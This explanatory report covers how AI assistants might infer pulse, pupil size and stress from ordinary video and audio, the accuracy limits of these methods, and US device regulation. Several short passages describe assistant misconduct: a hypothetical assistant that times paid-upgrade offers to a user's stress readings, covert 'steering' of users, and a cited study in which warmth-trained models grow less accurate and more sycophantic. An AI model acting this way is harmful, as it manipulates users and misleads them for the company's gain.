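# Governing physiological sensing by conversational assistants through ordinary cameras and microphones

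## From a camera or microphone to a claim about the body

A conversational assistant is an AI system that holds a spoken or written dialogue with a user, such as the general assistant ChatGPT or the companion chatbot Replika. Some of these systems now accept voice and video calls, and the sound and pictures contain information about the user's body. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) estimates the pulse from an ordinary video of a face, using the very slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat. Pupillometry measures the size of the pupil and changes in it. Voice stress analysis infers stress or deception from the acoustic features of speech, regardless of the words. Such methods are called physiological sensing. Most of them began with dedicated instruments such as chest electrodes and infrared eye trackers, but a phone can now roughly substitute for several of these instruments.

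Governing physiological sensing means settling what the readings can support, who may take them, and what anyone may do with the results. The question of what they can support comes first because claims that sound similar, such as "the assistant measured her pulse" and "the assistant could tell she was stressed", need very different evidence.

### The inference chain

Take a user on a video call whose assistant concludes that she is stressed and suggests a break. Between the camera and the suggestion lie five links:

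1. a raw recording: video frames and sound;
2. a bodily quantity: the pulse in beats per minute, the width of the pupil, the pitch of the voice;
3. a bodily state, such as fatigue or arousal, which is the body's general level of activation and rises with fear, excitement, effort or coffee;
4. a mental state: stress, anger, an intention;
5. an action: a suggestion, a change of tone, an offer, an alert to someone else.

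Any step in the chain can fail even when the others succeed, so the chance of an error grows with each step. If the first three steps were each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, all three would be right only about 73% of the time.

The steps also differ in how anyone could check them. A person who doubts a pulse estimate can compare it with an electrocardiogram, the reference measurement trusted for testing such a sensor, but no instrument provides an equivalent reference for anger. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, a Leiden doctoral thesis on emotion recognition technology, lists this lack of "ground truth" as one of the field's three main technical problems, along with noise and the fact that one expression can have many causes. Developers rely instead on annotators' interpretations, participants' own reports or proxy measures. A system can agree closely with these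 labels and still be wrong about the person.

### From the recording to a bodily quantity

In *Hallucinated Heartbeats*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2023) tested several pulse estimators on videos with no pulse to find: a still image repeated with added noise, a heavily compressed clip and a scene without a face. Models trained only on videos of live people still produced a realistic pulse waveform, and nothing in the output showed that it was false.

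The team then tried to fix this by adding pulseless clips to the training data and penalising the model for finding a regular rhythm in them, so that a bad input would give a flat or noisy line. A second program then sorted good waveforms from bad ones. The new training raised its accuracy slightly, from 73.7% to 75.8%, so it still misjudged about one case in four. Older, hand-designed methods were right 52 to 62% of the time. The compressed clips matter here because video calls also compress their pictures.

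### From a bodily quantity to a bodily state

The autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious control, connects the heart, the pupil and (more loosely) the voice to arousal. It has two main branches. The sympathetic branch speeds up the heart and activates the body in response to a threat, while the parasympathetic branch slows the heart and conserves energy. Both are always active, and the balance between them shifts.

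A ring of muscle under parasympathetic control narrows the pupil, while radial fibres under sympathetic control widen it (Mathôt, 2018, *Pupillometry*). The locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem, is especially active when a person is alert. It drives the muscle that widens the pupil and inhibits the nerves that narrow it, so arousal widens the pupil by two routes.

The voice is less closely tied to the body's state because speakers can control the muscles of the larynx at will. Arousal tends to raise the pitch by changing breathing and muscle tension, but a person can also raise it on purpose or because the room is noisy.

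Even a perfect measurement can lead to the wrong conclusion about a person's state, because the same quantity can have several causes. The pupil, for example, narrows in bright light and when the eyes focus on something near, and widens with arousal and mental effort. If a webcam records a widening pupil, the user may have become excited, but she may equally have started on a hard sum, dimmed the screen, or looked up from her phone at the far wall. Light has a particularly strong effect. The pupil begins to narrow about a fifth of a second after a light comes on, and after an intense blue light it stays slightly narrowed for many minutes. An assistant would have to know what the user was looking at, and how bright it was, before it could infer much about arousal from pupil width. Pulse is ambiguous in the same way, because a fast pulse may only mean that the user has just climbed the stairs.

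### From a bodily state to a mental state

Researchers commonly place emotions on two dimensions, which *Emotional valence through pupil* defines as valence (how positive or negative a feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is). Bodily signals mostly reflect arousal. *Pupillary and Microsaccadic Responses to Cognitive Effort and Emotional Arousal* reports that pupils widen at both pleasant and unpleasant pictures, compared with neutral ones. Knowing which branch of the nervous system dominates does not identify the emotion either. According to *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults*, the sympathetic branch dominates in fear, anxiety and anger, and the parasympathetic branch in relief and contentment but also in sadness.

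Psychologists have argued for a century over whether a finer pattern across many signals can separate the emotions. On the classical view, each emotion has its own bodily "fingerprint". The rival view is that an emotion such as anger is a population of varied episodes: people shout, cry, freeze or smile in anger, and each of these places different demands on the heart. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) tested the two views on 202 laboratory studies that had induced emotions in healthy adults and recorded measures such as heart rate, blood pressure and sweating. Average responses rose for 59.4% of the measures, but the pattern of responses did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses within a single emotion varied widely. The method of inducing the emotion, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little of that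 variation.

Researchers still dispute whether each emotion has its own bodily fingerprint. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* sets out the functionalist theory that each emotion evolved to meet a particular problem and has a matching bodily pattern. Some defenders of fingerprints add that laboratory emotions are too weak to produce the pattern, and that it would appear in real life. Even if they are right, this is little help to an assistant, because it would have to find the pattern in mild, everyday feelings, using two or three noisy signals where a laboratory has a dozen clean ones.

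In daily life, a watch's stress score was also only weakly related to how stressed people felt. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) followed 781 students for about three months. They wore a Garmin watch that computes a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, the variation between heartbeats, and movement. Four times a day they also rated the sentence "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. One extra point of felt stress went with about half a point on the watch's scale. The standardised association was 0.026, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match, and for a substantial number of students it was negative. The association for tiredness was somewhat stronger, at 0.082 in the expected direction, and sleep data matched students' reports well. Leiden University (2025) quotes one of the team as saying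 the stress data are "clearly not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress".

Garmin's proprietary formula may be part of the problem. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), heart rate alone tracked self-reported stress better than the watch's score did. In a third study, *Are you stressed or just excited?*, 95 students reported their emotions five times a day for 28 days. Their "stress" scores rose with strong and moderate positive emotions and showed no association with negative ones. These results all come from a sensor that touches the skin, and a camera across a desk is unlikely to do better.

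### From a mental state to an action

An assistant that correctly identifies how a user feels can still respond badly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to answer in a warmer, more empathetic style and then asked them factual and medical questions. On average, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals.

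The researchers then added a sentence to each question in which the user said how they felt, so the model did not have to guess. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. The warm models were also more likely to agree when a user stated a false belief.

Training the models in a cold, terse style did no comparable damage, so the probable cause is warmth rather than retraining in general. The five models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the trade-off better. The concern still applies to them, though, because people also find it hard to sound kind while contradicting someone, and models learn from human text.

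### What a conversational assistant adds

Emotion recognition and most of the problems above existed before chatbots. In the usual arrangement, as Prégent describes it, a system classifies a person's face and sends the result to a third party, such as a recruiter, teacher or security guard. An assistant changes this arrangement in several ways.

The user has already turned on the camera or microphone to show the assistant a broken tap or to talk while cooking, so sensing needs no new device or phone permission. Prégent recalls OpenAI's demonstration of 13 May 2024, in which a researcher asked ChatGPT to judge his emotions from his face and it answered that he looked "happy and cheerful with a big smile". The system would have received the same video even if he had not asked.

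Conversations with an assistant are also long and repeated, which could make the readings better. Siepe and colleagues found that the link between body and feeling differs a great deal from person to person. An assistant that talks to someone every day could learn that person's own pattern, which a one-off airport scan cannot do. The same history makes misuse easier. *What is emotional AI?*, an introduction by the research group Emotional AI Lab, warns of users being "steered" through emotional data gathered over months of conversation. It also says that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not measure the body but infer emotion from what people write and, increasingly, from voice and images.

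Most importantly, the same system takes the reading and replies to the user. There is no recruiter or guard in between who might notice that a reading is absurd. The assistant can soften its voice, take another reading, and soften its voice further. From here on, "steering" means using a reading of the user's state to change what the user does or believes. This loop could steer a user within a single call without the user or anyone at the company noticing.

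### Four test uses

Laws on AI, personal data, biometrics and health use different words for overlapping things, which makes them hard to compare in the abstract. To make comparison easier, the sections on law apply each law to the same four hypothetical uses of an assistant.

The simplest case is a pulse reading on request. A user on a video call asks for her heart rate and holds still, and the assistant gives a number. The inference stops at the second link, the user knows what is happening, and she can check the answer by taking her pulse at her wrist. The main danger is that the assistant confidently gives a number without a measurement to support it.

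Another example is an assistant that infers late in the evening, from slow speech and drooping eyelids, that a user is tired, and shortens its replies without being asked or saying why. It is inferring a bodily condition, not an emotion, but tiredness is also a feeling, and some laws treat bodily conditions and emotions differently. If the inference is wrong, an alert user gets a shorter answer than she wanted and may never find out why.

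An assistant that hears a raised, clipped voice and becomes gentler and more apologetic goes one link further, because it infers a mental state, frustration. Many people would welcome this gentleness from a human helper. But the user may have raised their voice only because of a bad line or a loud kitchen, and the results of Ibrahim and colleagues give some reason to fear that the gentler answer will also be less accurate.

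The last is an offer timed to a stressed user. The assistant's software estimates stress from pulse and voice, waits for a high reading, and then proposes a paid upgrade. Every step serves the company, and the weakness of the science protects the user less than one might hope. If people with a fast pulse buy more often, the timing increases sales even when the assistant mistakes delight for stress.

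## Heart rate from a phone's front camera

Remote photoplethysmography works because each heartbeat pushes a little extra blood into the small vessels of the face. Haemoglobin, the pigment that makes blood red, absorbs light, especially green light, so the skin reflects slightly less of it for a fraction of a second. The method can come within one beat per minute of an electrocardiogram when the room is bright and the person is silent and still, but conversations rarely meet those conditions.

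### From video to beats per minute

Methods that need no training data mostly follow the same steps, which Maleki, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *SkinMap*, lay out in order:

1. Find the face, or any visible skin, and follow it from frame to frame.
2. Select the useful skin. The forehead and cheeks give the strongest signal, while the eyes, lips and hair add noise.
3. Average the red, green and blue values over that skin. Each frame becomes three numbers, and the clip becomes three wavy lines.
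4. Combine the three lines into one, so that changes due to movement and lighting cancel.
5. Filter out any rhythm too slow or too fast for a human pulse. A typical filter keeps 0.7 to 3 cycles per second, or 42 to 180 beats per minute.
6. Find the strongest rhythm that remains and report it as the heart rate.

Combining the colours is the main step in separating the pulse from changes in lighting. If a passing cloud cuts the light on the face by 5%, red, green and blue all fall by about 5%, whereas a heartbeat changes green more than the other two. A common method called POS (plane orthogonal to skin) uses this difference. It divides each colour by its own average and then calculates G − B and G + B − 2R, so an equal change in all three colours cancels out of both results. POS then scales the second result to the size of the first and adds them, which leaves mostly pulse. The method works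 less well when the light changes colour as well as brightness, or when the head turns and the camera records a different patch of skin.

The length of the clip limits the precision of the last step. A clip of T seconds separates rhythms only in steps of 1/T cycles per second. With 8 seconds of video, the step is 1/8 of a cycle per second, or 7.5 beats per minute, so the possible answers near a normal resting pulse are 60, 67.5, 75 and 82.5. If a heart beats 71 times a minute, a program that picks the strongest rhythm will be wrong by about 4 beats per minute even with perfect video. A 30-second clip would reduce the step to 2 beats per minute, but the user would have to hold still for longer.

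Developers therefore use neural networks for short clips, trained on many videos with known heart rates. Google's network converts the clip into an artificial pulse wave, assigns a probability to each possible heart rate and reports the average weighted by those probabilities. If it assigned 50% each to 67.5 and 75 beats per minute, it would report 71.25, so its answer can fall between two steps.

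### Google's study of everyday phone use

The largest test so far appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. A team at Google built a research system called PHRM (passive heart rate monitoring), which films the owner's face for 8 seconds at a time after the owner unlocks the phone. In *Towards passive heart health monitoring via smartphone camera*, Teasley and Poh (2026) report over 350,000 clips from nearly 700 people. A preprint of the study, *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2025), reports about 412,000 clips. Both give the same main accuracy figures, and the preprint has more detail on the clips that the system rejected.

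In the study's laboratory arm, the team trained the system on 365 people under varied lighting and levels of exercise, then tested it on 104 others who wore chest electrodes. In the "free-living" arm, 231 people installed an app on their own phones and used them as normal for eight days while wearing an electrocardiogram chest strap and a wrist-worn Fitbit. The app collected about 231 clips per person per day. The team reserved 101 of these people for the final test.

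They measured accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is the average size of the error as a percentage of the true heart rate. If the true rate is 80 beats per minute and the phone gives 72 or 88, the error is 10%. The US industry standard for consumer heart rate monitors allows a MAPE of up to 10%, which is an average error of 6 beats per minute at a pulse of 60 and 15 at 150.

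PHRM met this target for light, medium and dark skin. Fifteen other leading models, which the team ran on the same videos, did not. The preprint by Liao and colleagues breaks the results down as follows:

| Skin tone | Error in the laboratory (MAPE) | Error in daily life (MAPE) | Daily-life clips that gave a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 3.81% | 5.04% | 58% |
| Medium | 4.43% | 5.12% | 45% |
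| Dark | 8.93% | 7.84% | 25% |
| All | 5.65% | 6.09% | 43% |

The last column matters as much as the others because PHRM does not give a reading for every clip. It calculates a confidence score for each estimate from how tightly the probabilities cluster around one heart rate, and discards the clip if they spread too widely. The team set the cut-off on separate data so that the error stayed under 8% for each skin-tone group and differed by less than 3 percentage points between groups. This evened out the accuracy, but PHRM then discarded 57% of all clips and 75% of those from people with dark skin. Melanin absorbs light before it reaches the blood vessels, so the pulse signal is weaker in dark skin. The team also could not rule out other differences between the groups, such as their phones, lighting or movement.

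Failed attempts would delay the answer when a user asks an assistant for a pulse reading. If each 8-second attempt succeeded independently at these rates, the average wait would be about 14 seconds for a user with light skin and 32 seconds for a user with dark skin. In practice, one failure tends to follow another because a badly lit room stays badly lit, so some users would get no reading at all.

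Even among the readings that PHRM accepted, individual errors could be large. The average reading was 0.64 beats per minute too low, which is negligible, but 95% of readings fell between about 11 beats per minute below the true value and 10 above it.

Averaging helps with estimating resting heart rate, which doctors use as a sign of cardiovascular health. PHRM needs at least 20 good readings in a day. It takes a value near the bottom of that day's range and adjusts it using data from earlier days. Of the 101 people, 90 had at least one day with enough readings, and the system produced a result on 73.6% of their days. The result differed from the Fitbit's by an average of 4.39 beats per minute, within the team's target of 5. For people with dark skin, the system met the target only from the third day onwards.

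### What changes in a video call

A person who has just unlocked a phone is looking straight at it from close up, but laboratory tests of the method usually also require stillness and silence. *Facial video photoplethysmography for measuring average and quasi-instantaneous heart rate* (2025) describes a test on 35 young, white volunteers, who sat without speaking about 30 centimetres from a phone on a tripod, with a ring lamp on their faces. The commercial software Shen.AI Vitals was wrong by 0.1 beats per minute over a minute and 0.4 over 4 seconds. Simple frequency analysis of a 4-second clip would give heart rate in steps of 15 beats per minute, so the software must have used a finer method, probably measuring the time between peaks, which works well when the signal is clean. The vendor, MX Labs, supported the study and calculated the readings on its own servers, but took no part in the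 analysis.

Users talk during calls, and talking made heart rate readings less accurate in two sets of recordings. Maleki and colleagues filmed 20 people for 30 seconds in each of four situations. Their program's error was 6.9 beats per minute at rest, 12.7 when people talked and 12.0 when they turned their heads quickly. EfficientPhys, a neural network trained on videos of people sitting still, had a smaller error at rest (1.9) but larger errors during talking (22.9) and head turns (21.5). On a larger set of recordings from 56 people, the error of Maleki's program rose from 5.2 at rest to 12.0 during speech, or 16.8% of the true rate. The error was 10.1 during mental arithmetic, which is closer to what a user does while working with an assistant.

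These figures include every clip, whereas Google's leave out the rejected ones, so the two are not directly comparable. The Google team saw frequent talking and head movement in the videos of the few participants with large errors, so some bad clips had still passed the filter. An assistant could avoid part of this problem by taking readings while it speaks and the user listens.

Changing light causes larger errors than dim light. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Remote Physiological Signal Measurement under Dynamic Lighting Conditions at Night*, filmed 98 young adults in a blackout booth, with a desk lamp lighting their faces at 10 to 100 lux (the well-lit laboratory above had about 1,700). With the lamp steady, the best neural network, which had been trained on similar videos of other people, was wrong by 1.3 beats per minute. When the researchers moved the lamp and varied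 its brightness, the error rose to 5.3. Under the moving lamp, networks trained only on the standard public datasets were wrong by 14 to 23 beats per minute, and POS was wrong by 19. If someone takes a call in a dark room while a film or game plays on the screen, the light on their face may be more like the moving lamp than the steady one.

A raised heart rate is also harder to measure, which is a problem for detecting stress. In the recordings by Maleki and colleagues, errors after exercise were around 30 beats per minute or more for every program. One reason is that the standard training videos mostly show people at rest, so they contain few fast pulses. Li and colleagues got better results by changing the speed of training clips, so that a clip of a slow pulse could also serve as an example of a fast one. Google's team did this too, and in the laboratory PHRM's error after exercise was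 only 2.2 beats per minute. However, PHRM accepted 62% of the clips recorded after exercise, compared with 78% of those recorded at rest.

Compression can also remove the pulse signal. To save data, video software sends a complete picture only now and then, and in between it sends only the differences that a viewer would notice, which do not include the pulse. Google's team avoided the problem by saving every frame as a separate picture at the highest quality. Álvarez Casado, Sharifipour and colleagues (2025), in *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Real-Time Remote Photoplethysmography (rPPG) Acquisition System*, list compression, lost frames and uneven network delays among the obstacles to live measurement, but do not measure how much each one reduces accuracy. The false pulses that Speth and colleagues found in heavily compressed clips suggest that the loss from compression can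 be large.

Pulse measurement therefore depends heavily on where the software runs. PHRM is small enough to run on the phone, where it has the original video. If an assistant's model runs in a data centre, it receives only the compressed video, unless the app estimates the pulse first and sends that number too. The app could also filter the pulse out of the video before it leaves the phone.

All of these problems are worse for people whom the training videos leave out. Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi (2025), in *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets*, examined 100 studies of the method and found that most used videos of people with light skin. The most popular dataset, used in 26% of the studies, has 42 people, and the second has 10. The researchers had to guess skin tone from labels such as "White" and "Asian", so their skin tone percentages are rough. They also cite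 earlier work in which error rose from 5.2 beats per minute for light skin to 14.1 for dark skin with older, hand-designed methods, and from 6.0 to 9.5 with neural networks. To close this gap, Google made sure that people with dark skin were at least a third of each dataset, and it largely succeeded for accuracy.

### Whether a camera can measure stress

Wearables usually estimate stress from heart rate variability, the variation in the time between one beat and the next. Even at a steady 60 beats per minute, three successive gaps might be 970, 1,040 and 990 milliseconds. Two common measures of this variation are SDNN, the standard deviation of the gaps, and RMSSD, the square root of the average squared difference between neighbouring gaps. In this example the differences are 70 and −50 milliseconds, so RMSSD is about 61 milliseconds. RMSSD mostly reflects the activity of the parasympathetic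 nervous system, which slows the heart, so a low value can be a sign of stress.

Heart rate variability is far harder to measure from video than pulse rate. At 30 frames per second, each frame lasts 33 milliseconds. If the software places a beat one frame too late, the pulse rate over 20 seconds hardly changes, because the error is a tiny part of the total time. But the late beat lengthens one gap between beats and shortens the next, which adds to the apparent variability.

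Nešković and Miljković (2026), in *A Signal Extraction Approach for Remote Heart Rate Variability Assessment*, measured pulse rate and heart rate variability from video of 29 people, first sitting still and then in a driving simulator. Their best method had an average pulse rate error of 1.9 beats per minute. For variability, the lowest errors were 61 milliseconds for SDNN and 81 for RMSSD, both larger than the true resting average of 44 milliseconds for each measure. Going by the spread of the true values, a program that ignored the video and always output 44 would probably have come closer. Even these results are optimistic, because the researchers used an electrocardiogram to choose which patch of the face to measure, and an assistant doesn't have one.

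The paper describes it as somewhat reassuring that the camera, like the electrocardiogram, found no significant difference in heart rate variability between rest and driving. This is weak evidence, since a very noisy sensor would also find no difference. To show that a camera can track variability, researchers would need to test it in a situation where variability changes.

In the same experiment, the drivers' average pulse rose from 71 beats per minute at rest to 82 in the simulator, where a sudden dense fog was meant to alarm them. Some of the rise may have come from the physical effort of driving, and an annoying email would probably raise the pulse by less.

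Measurement error alone can produce an apparent rise of 10 beats per minute between two readings. PHRM's accepted readings imply a standard error of about 5.5 beats, so the difference between two independent readings has a standard error of 5.5 × √2, or about 7.8. If a user's pulse did not change, the second reading would be at least 10 beats higher about one time in ten. A real rise of 10 would look like a fall just as often. Heart rate also varies at rest. In the Shen.AI test, most volunteers' heart rates stayed within about 5 beats either way during a minute of sitting quietly, but one person's ranged from 80 to 117.

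Averaging sixteen independent readings would cut the random error to a quarter, but it would not remove an error that affects every reading of one person, such as a constant bias from poor light. Over a long call, an assistant could plausibly notice that a user's pulse was higher than usual for that user, which would indicate arousal but not its cause.

### When a pulse reading becomes a medical device

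Under US law, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, also leaves low-risk "general wellness" products alone, and it counts stress management as a wellness purpose.

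An assistant that reports "about 72 beats per minute" to a curious user probably falls outside medical device rules. If the company advertises the same reading as a way to detect an irregular heartbeat, or sells it to clinics for monitoring patients, it is selling a medical device. Chatbots make this distinction harder to apply because they write a new reply for each user. A company's marketing may never mention disease, but a user who sees a reading of 115 is likely to ask whether it is dangerous, and the reply may amount to a diagnosis.

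The FDA created a category for software that measures pulse or breathing with a camera in 2021, when it authorised a system from the British company Oxehealth. The category is in class II, for moderate risk. A company that wants to sell a similar product for medical use normally files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The company has to provide clinical data comparing the software with a reference measurement, specify what camera the software needs, and warn users about conditions that spoil the reading, such as movement.

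Skin tone is likely to get more attention in such reviews. After reports that pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that measure blood oxygen, are less accurate on dark skin, the FDA drafted guidance on testing them across skin tones. Teasley and Poh note that Google's recruitment matched the groups the FDA later proposed. A company that trained its software only on the popular public datasets would have trouble showing that its data matched those groups.

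A wellness product needs none of this evidence before it goes on sale, although the general ban on deceptive advertising still applies. A company can therefore sell a feature that claims to help users manage stress with less proof than a clinical pulse monitor would need, even though pulse is much easier to measure than stress.

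## Pupil size from a webcam

A camera can measure the pulse by averaging thousands of pixels of skin, but pupillometry requires detecting small changes at the edge of the pupil, a dark disc a few millimetres wide. Laboratories track those changes with infrared cameras under steady light. A video call uses an ordinary camera, and the light on the user's face changes whenever the screen does.

### How far each influence moves the pupil

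The adult pupil ranges from about 2 to 8 mm across, and light accounts for most of that range. In *Effects of different light incident angles via a head-mounted device*, pupils averaged 7.6 mm in the dark and shrank to 4.2 or 2.9 mm in bright light, depending on its angle. A screen alone can cause a large change. *Early ERPs to faces* reports that a typical 20-year-old's pupil was about 7 mm with a very dim display and 5 mm with one about a hundred times brighter. In *Colour Perception in Immersive Virtual Reality* (2025), pupils were almost twice as wide when people looked at black as when they looked at white.

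Viewing distance has a smaller effect. *Effects of Extended Viewing Distance on Accommodative Response and Pupil Size* reports an average pupil size of 3.97 mm when people looked at a target 40 cm away and 4.18 mm at 2.3 metres, a difference of about 0.2 mm.

Mental effort and arousal also have small effects on pupil size. The largest changes from thinking are about 0.5 mm, according to Zhang, Malaval and colleagues (2022), in *Luminance effects on pupil dilation in speech-in-noise recognition*, and 0.1 or 0.2 mm is common. That is no more than the change from viewing distance. The pupil also fluctuates for no obvious reason, by up to 0.5 mm according to *Stress Levels Escalate When Repeatedly Performing Tasks Involving Threats*.

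In principle, software could predict the effect of light and subtract it. Lazar, Degen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation of pupil size in natural vision across the human lifespan*, followed 83 people through everyday tasks, indoors and outdoors, with a wearable infrared tracker and a light sensor on the forehead. Pupil size depended on light level and age, and the team found no sign that sex, iris colour or caffeine mattered. But a prediction for the average person is too rough to reveal a change of 0.2 mm. In the bright-light experiment above, pupil size in the same darkness varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. An assistant would have to learn how each user's pupils respond to light.

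Even that might not be enough, because light also changes how much the pupil widens with effort. Zhang and colleagues asked 28 people to listen to sentences in noise while wearing infrared eye-tracking glasses. Difficult sentences widened the pupil more than easy ones, but the size of the difference depended on the room lighting, and the measure worked better at intermediate light levels than in darkness or the brightest condition. In some earlier studies, darkness enlarged the effect of effort, while in another it hid the effect.

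### What a webcam can resolve

A webcam with a 70-degree field of view, 60 cm from the face, captures a strip about 84 cm wide (2 × 60 × tan 35°). If the picture is 1,920 pixels across, each millimetre spans about 2.3 pixels. The iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, is about 11.7 mm across in most adults, so it spans about 27 pixels. A dilation of 0.2 mm spans less than half a pixel.

The same calculation for other set-ups, all with a 70-degree field of view, gives:

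| Camera | Pixels per mm | Width of iris | Dilation of 0.2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam at 60 cm, 1,920 pixels across | 2.3 | 27 pixels | 0.46 pixels |
| Webcam at 60 cm, 1,280 pixels across | 1.5 | 18 pixels | 0.30 pixels |
| Webcam at 60 cm, 640 pixels across | 0.8 | 9 pixels | 0.15 pixels |
| Phone at 30 cm, 1,920 pixels along its longer side | 4.6 | 53 pixels | 0.91 pixels |

Software can sometimes detect changes in pupil size smaller than a pixel. A pixel on the edge of the pupil records a blend of the black pupil and the coloured iris, and the blend shifts as the edge moves. If the picture is sharp and clean, software can use this to locate the edge to within a fraction of a pixel. Video calls make this harder because compression discards fine detail and a poor connection reduces the resolution. A 4K webcam, with 3,840 pixels across, would match the phone in the table if the call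 kept its full resolution.

Head movement adds another error. If a user leans in from 60 cm to 57 cm, a 4 mm pupil looks 4.2 mm wide, and this apparent increase is as large as the effect of mental effort. Software can correct for this by dividing pupil width by iris width, since both grow together in the picture, but it must then find the edge of the iris accurately as well as the edge of the pupil. The ratio for a 4 mm pupil is 0.34, and a 0.2 mm dilation raises it to 0.36.

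### Dark eyes, glasses and blinks

Laboratories use infrared cameras because melanin, the pigment in the iris, reflects infrared light, so even a dark brown iris looks bright around a black pupil. In visible light melanin absorbs much more, so a brown iris, which most people have, can look almost as dark as the pupil.

Barry and Wang (2023), in *Racially fair pupillometry measurements for RGB smartphone cameras*, tried to solve this with a phone attachment that has its own lights and lets through only the reddest visible light. Across four phone models, it raised the contrast between pupil and iris by an average of 451%. In a test with flashes of light, its readings of relative pupil size differed from those of a clinical pupillometer by 2.4% on average. A user on a video call would not have this attachment. Some phones have had an infrared camera for face unlock, but Barry and Wang report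 that Google and Motorola had dropped it and that other makers generally do not let outside developers use theirs. That restriction would not apply to a phone maker's own assistant.

Reflections of the screen in a person's glasses can hide the pupil, and the main webcam dataset excludes people who wear glasses. A blink hides the pupil for up to a fifth of a second, and software normally discards those frames or fills the gap with an estimate. Zhang and colleagues lost an average of 15% of their data to blinks in the experiment on lighting. In a trial run for the study by Lazar and colleagues, about 30% of the images were unusable because people blinked, looked to the side or had eyelashes in the way, even though the infrared camera sat close to the eye.

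Infrared trackers can detect very small changes in pupil size. *Pupil dilation tracks the dynamics of mnemonic interference resolution* describes one that works from 70 cm away and, according to its maker, detects changes of 0.004 mm. Absolute size is harder to measure. In *Technical validation of a virtual reality-based eye tracker for neuro-ophthalmic assessment*, two dedicated devices differed by about 0.5 mm on average. Researchers who study effort therefore usually measure the change from a moment just before each task and average it over many trials. Laboratory findings that pupils widen with effort usually refer to this average, recorded in controlled light.

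### Tests with webcams

*PupilSense* (Shah, Watanabe and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest public collection of webcam images with known pupil sizes. The team recorded 51 people with a computer's built-in camera, whose images were 1,280 pixels wide, while an eye tracker measured their pupils for reference. Participants chose their own distance from the screen, which changed colour between clips to make their pupils widen and narrow. The team trained neural networks on everyone except one person, tested them on that person, and repeated this for each participant. The average error was 3.2 to 4.3%, or about 0.13 to 0.17 mm for a 4 mm pupil, which is surprisingly good for eye images only 32 pixels wide and 16 high.

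But the screen also lit the participants' faces, so the networks may have inferred pupil size partly from the light. If black screens went with wide pupils, a dim face would be a clue to pupil size even when the pupil was too blurred to measure. Testing on new people does not rule this out, because everyone saw the same colours. A stronger test would keep the light constant and make participants think harder, but the average error is about as large as the dilation such a test would look for.

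Some of the same researchers then tried enlarging the pictures with software before measuring. *Webcam-based Pupil Diameter Prediction Benefits from Upscaling* (Shah, Moser and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results, although it concludes that enlarging consistently helps. The best error for the left eye fell only from 0.126 to 0.123 mm, and many of the enlarged versions did worse than the originals. Such software fills in plausible detail that may not match the real eye, and one program drew unnatural pupils when given only the eye region.

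In *Webcam-Based Pain Measurement Using Pupillary Diameter* (April 2026), Shamantseva, Polyakov and colleagues used an ordinary webcam to measure how the pupil responds to pain. They placed the camera 10 to 15 cm from the eye, lit the eye with a lamp and stuck a small marker below it to show the scale. Twelve volunteers received increasingly strong electrical pulses to the spine until they asked to stop or the pulses reached the maximum strength. Among the nine who asked to stop at least once, standard pulses widened the pupil by a median of 0.9 mm, a significant change. A gentler type of pulse widened it by 0.2 mm, which the team could not distinguish from no change.

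The researchers also compared the software with a person marking the pupil's edge in the same frames. The median difference was 0.016 mm, but most individual differences fell between −0.62 and +0.52 mm. So even with a lamp and a camera almost touching the face, the system was suited to measuring large changes averaged over a group.

### Tests with phones

Most phone studies measure the light reflex, the narrowing of the pupil in bright light, which doctors use to check for brain injury. The reflex is easier to measure than the pupil's response to effort because the pupil often narrows by 2 mm or more. Ordinary phone cameras still have trouble measuring it. *Evaluation of two portable pupillometers to assess clinical utility* (McKay, Kohn and colleagues, 2020) reports that an iPhone pupillometer failed in 30% of attempts, compared with 4% for an infrared device. *SKINOPATHY AI* (2026) describes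 a newer app that followed the reflex in 17 of 20 recordings and gave a quality warning for the other three.

A reading can also look normal and be wrong. Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Using smartphone pupillometer application to measure pupil size and light reflex*, tested their own app on 50 volunteers and called it an unsuccessful prototype. For the right eye, the app measured a typical pupil narrowing of 27%, compared with 35% on a commercial pupillometer. The middle half of the app's results lay between 27 and 28%, while the pupillometer's ranged from about 32 to 38%. The app's consistency was not evidence of accuracy, because it gave nearly everyone the same reading.

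The infrared cameras in phones are better at measuring the pupil's response to light, but not its response to mental effort. Barry, De Souza and colleagues (2022), in *At-Home Pupillometry using Smartphone Facial Identification Cameras*, asked volunteers to hold a Google Pixel 4 within a few centimetres of one eye while a clinical pupillometer measured the other. The median error was 0.27 mm during the light reflex. When people memorised a string of nine digits, the average error was 0.96 mm, several times the change that mental effort usually causes. The researchers noticed that people tended to move towards the phone as they concentrated, and suspected that this made their pupils look larger, an error that could be mistaken for the expected effect of concentration.

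### A phone study of depression

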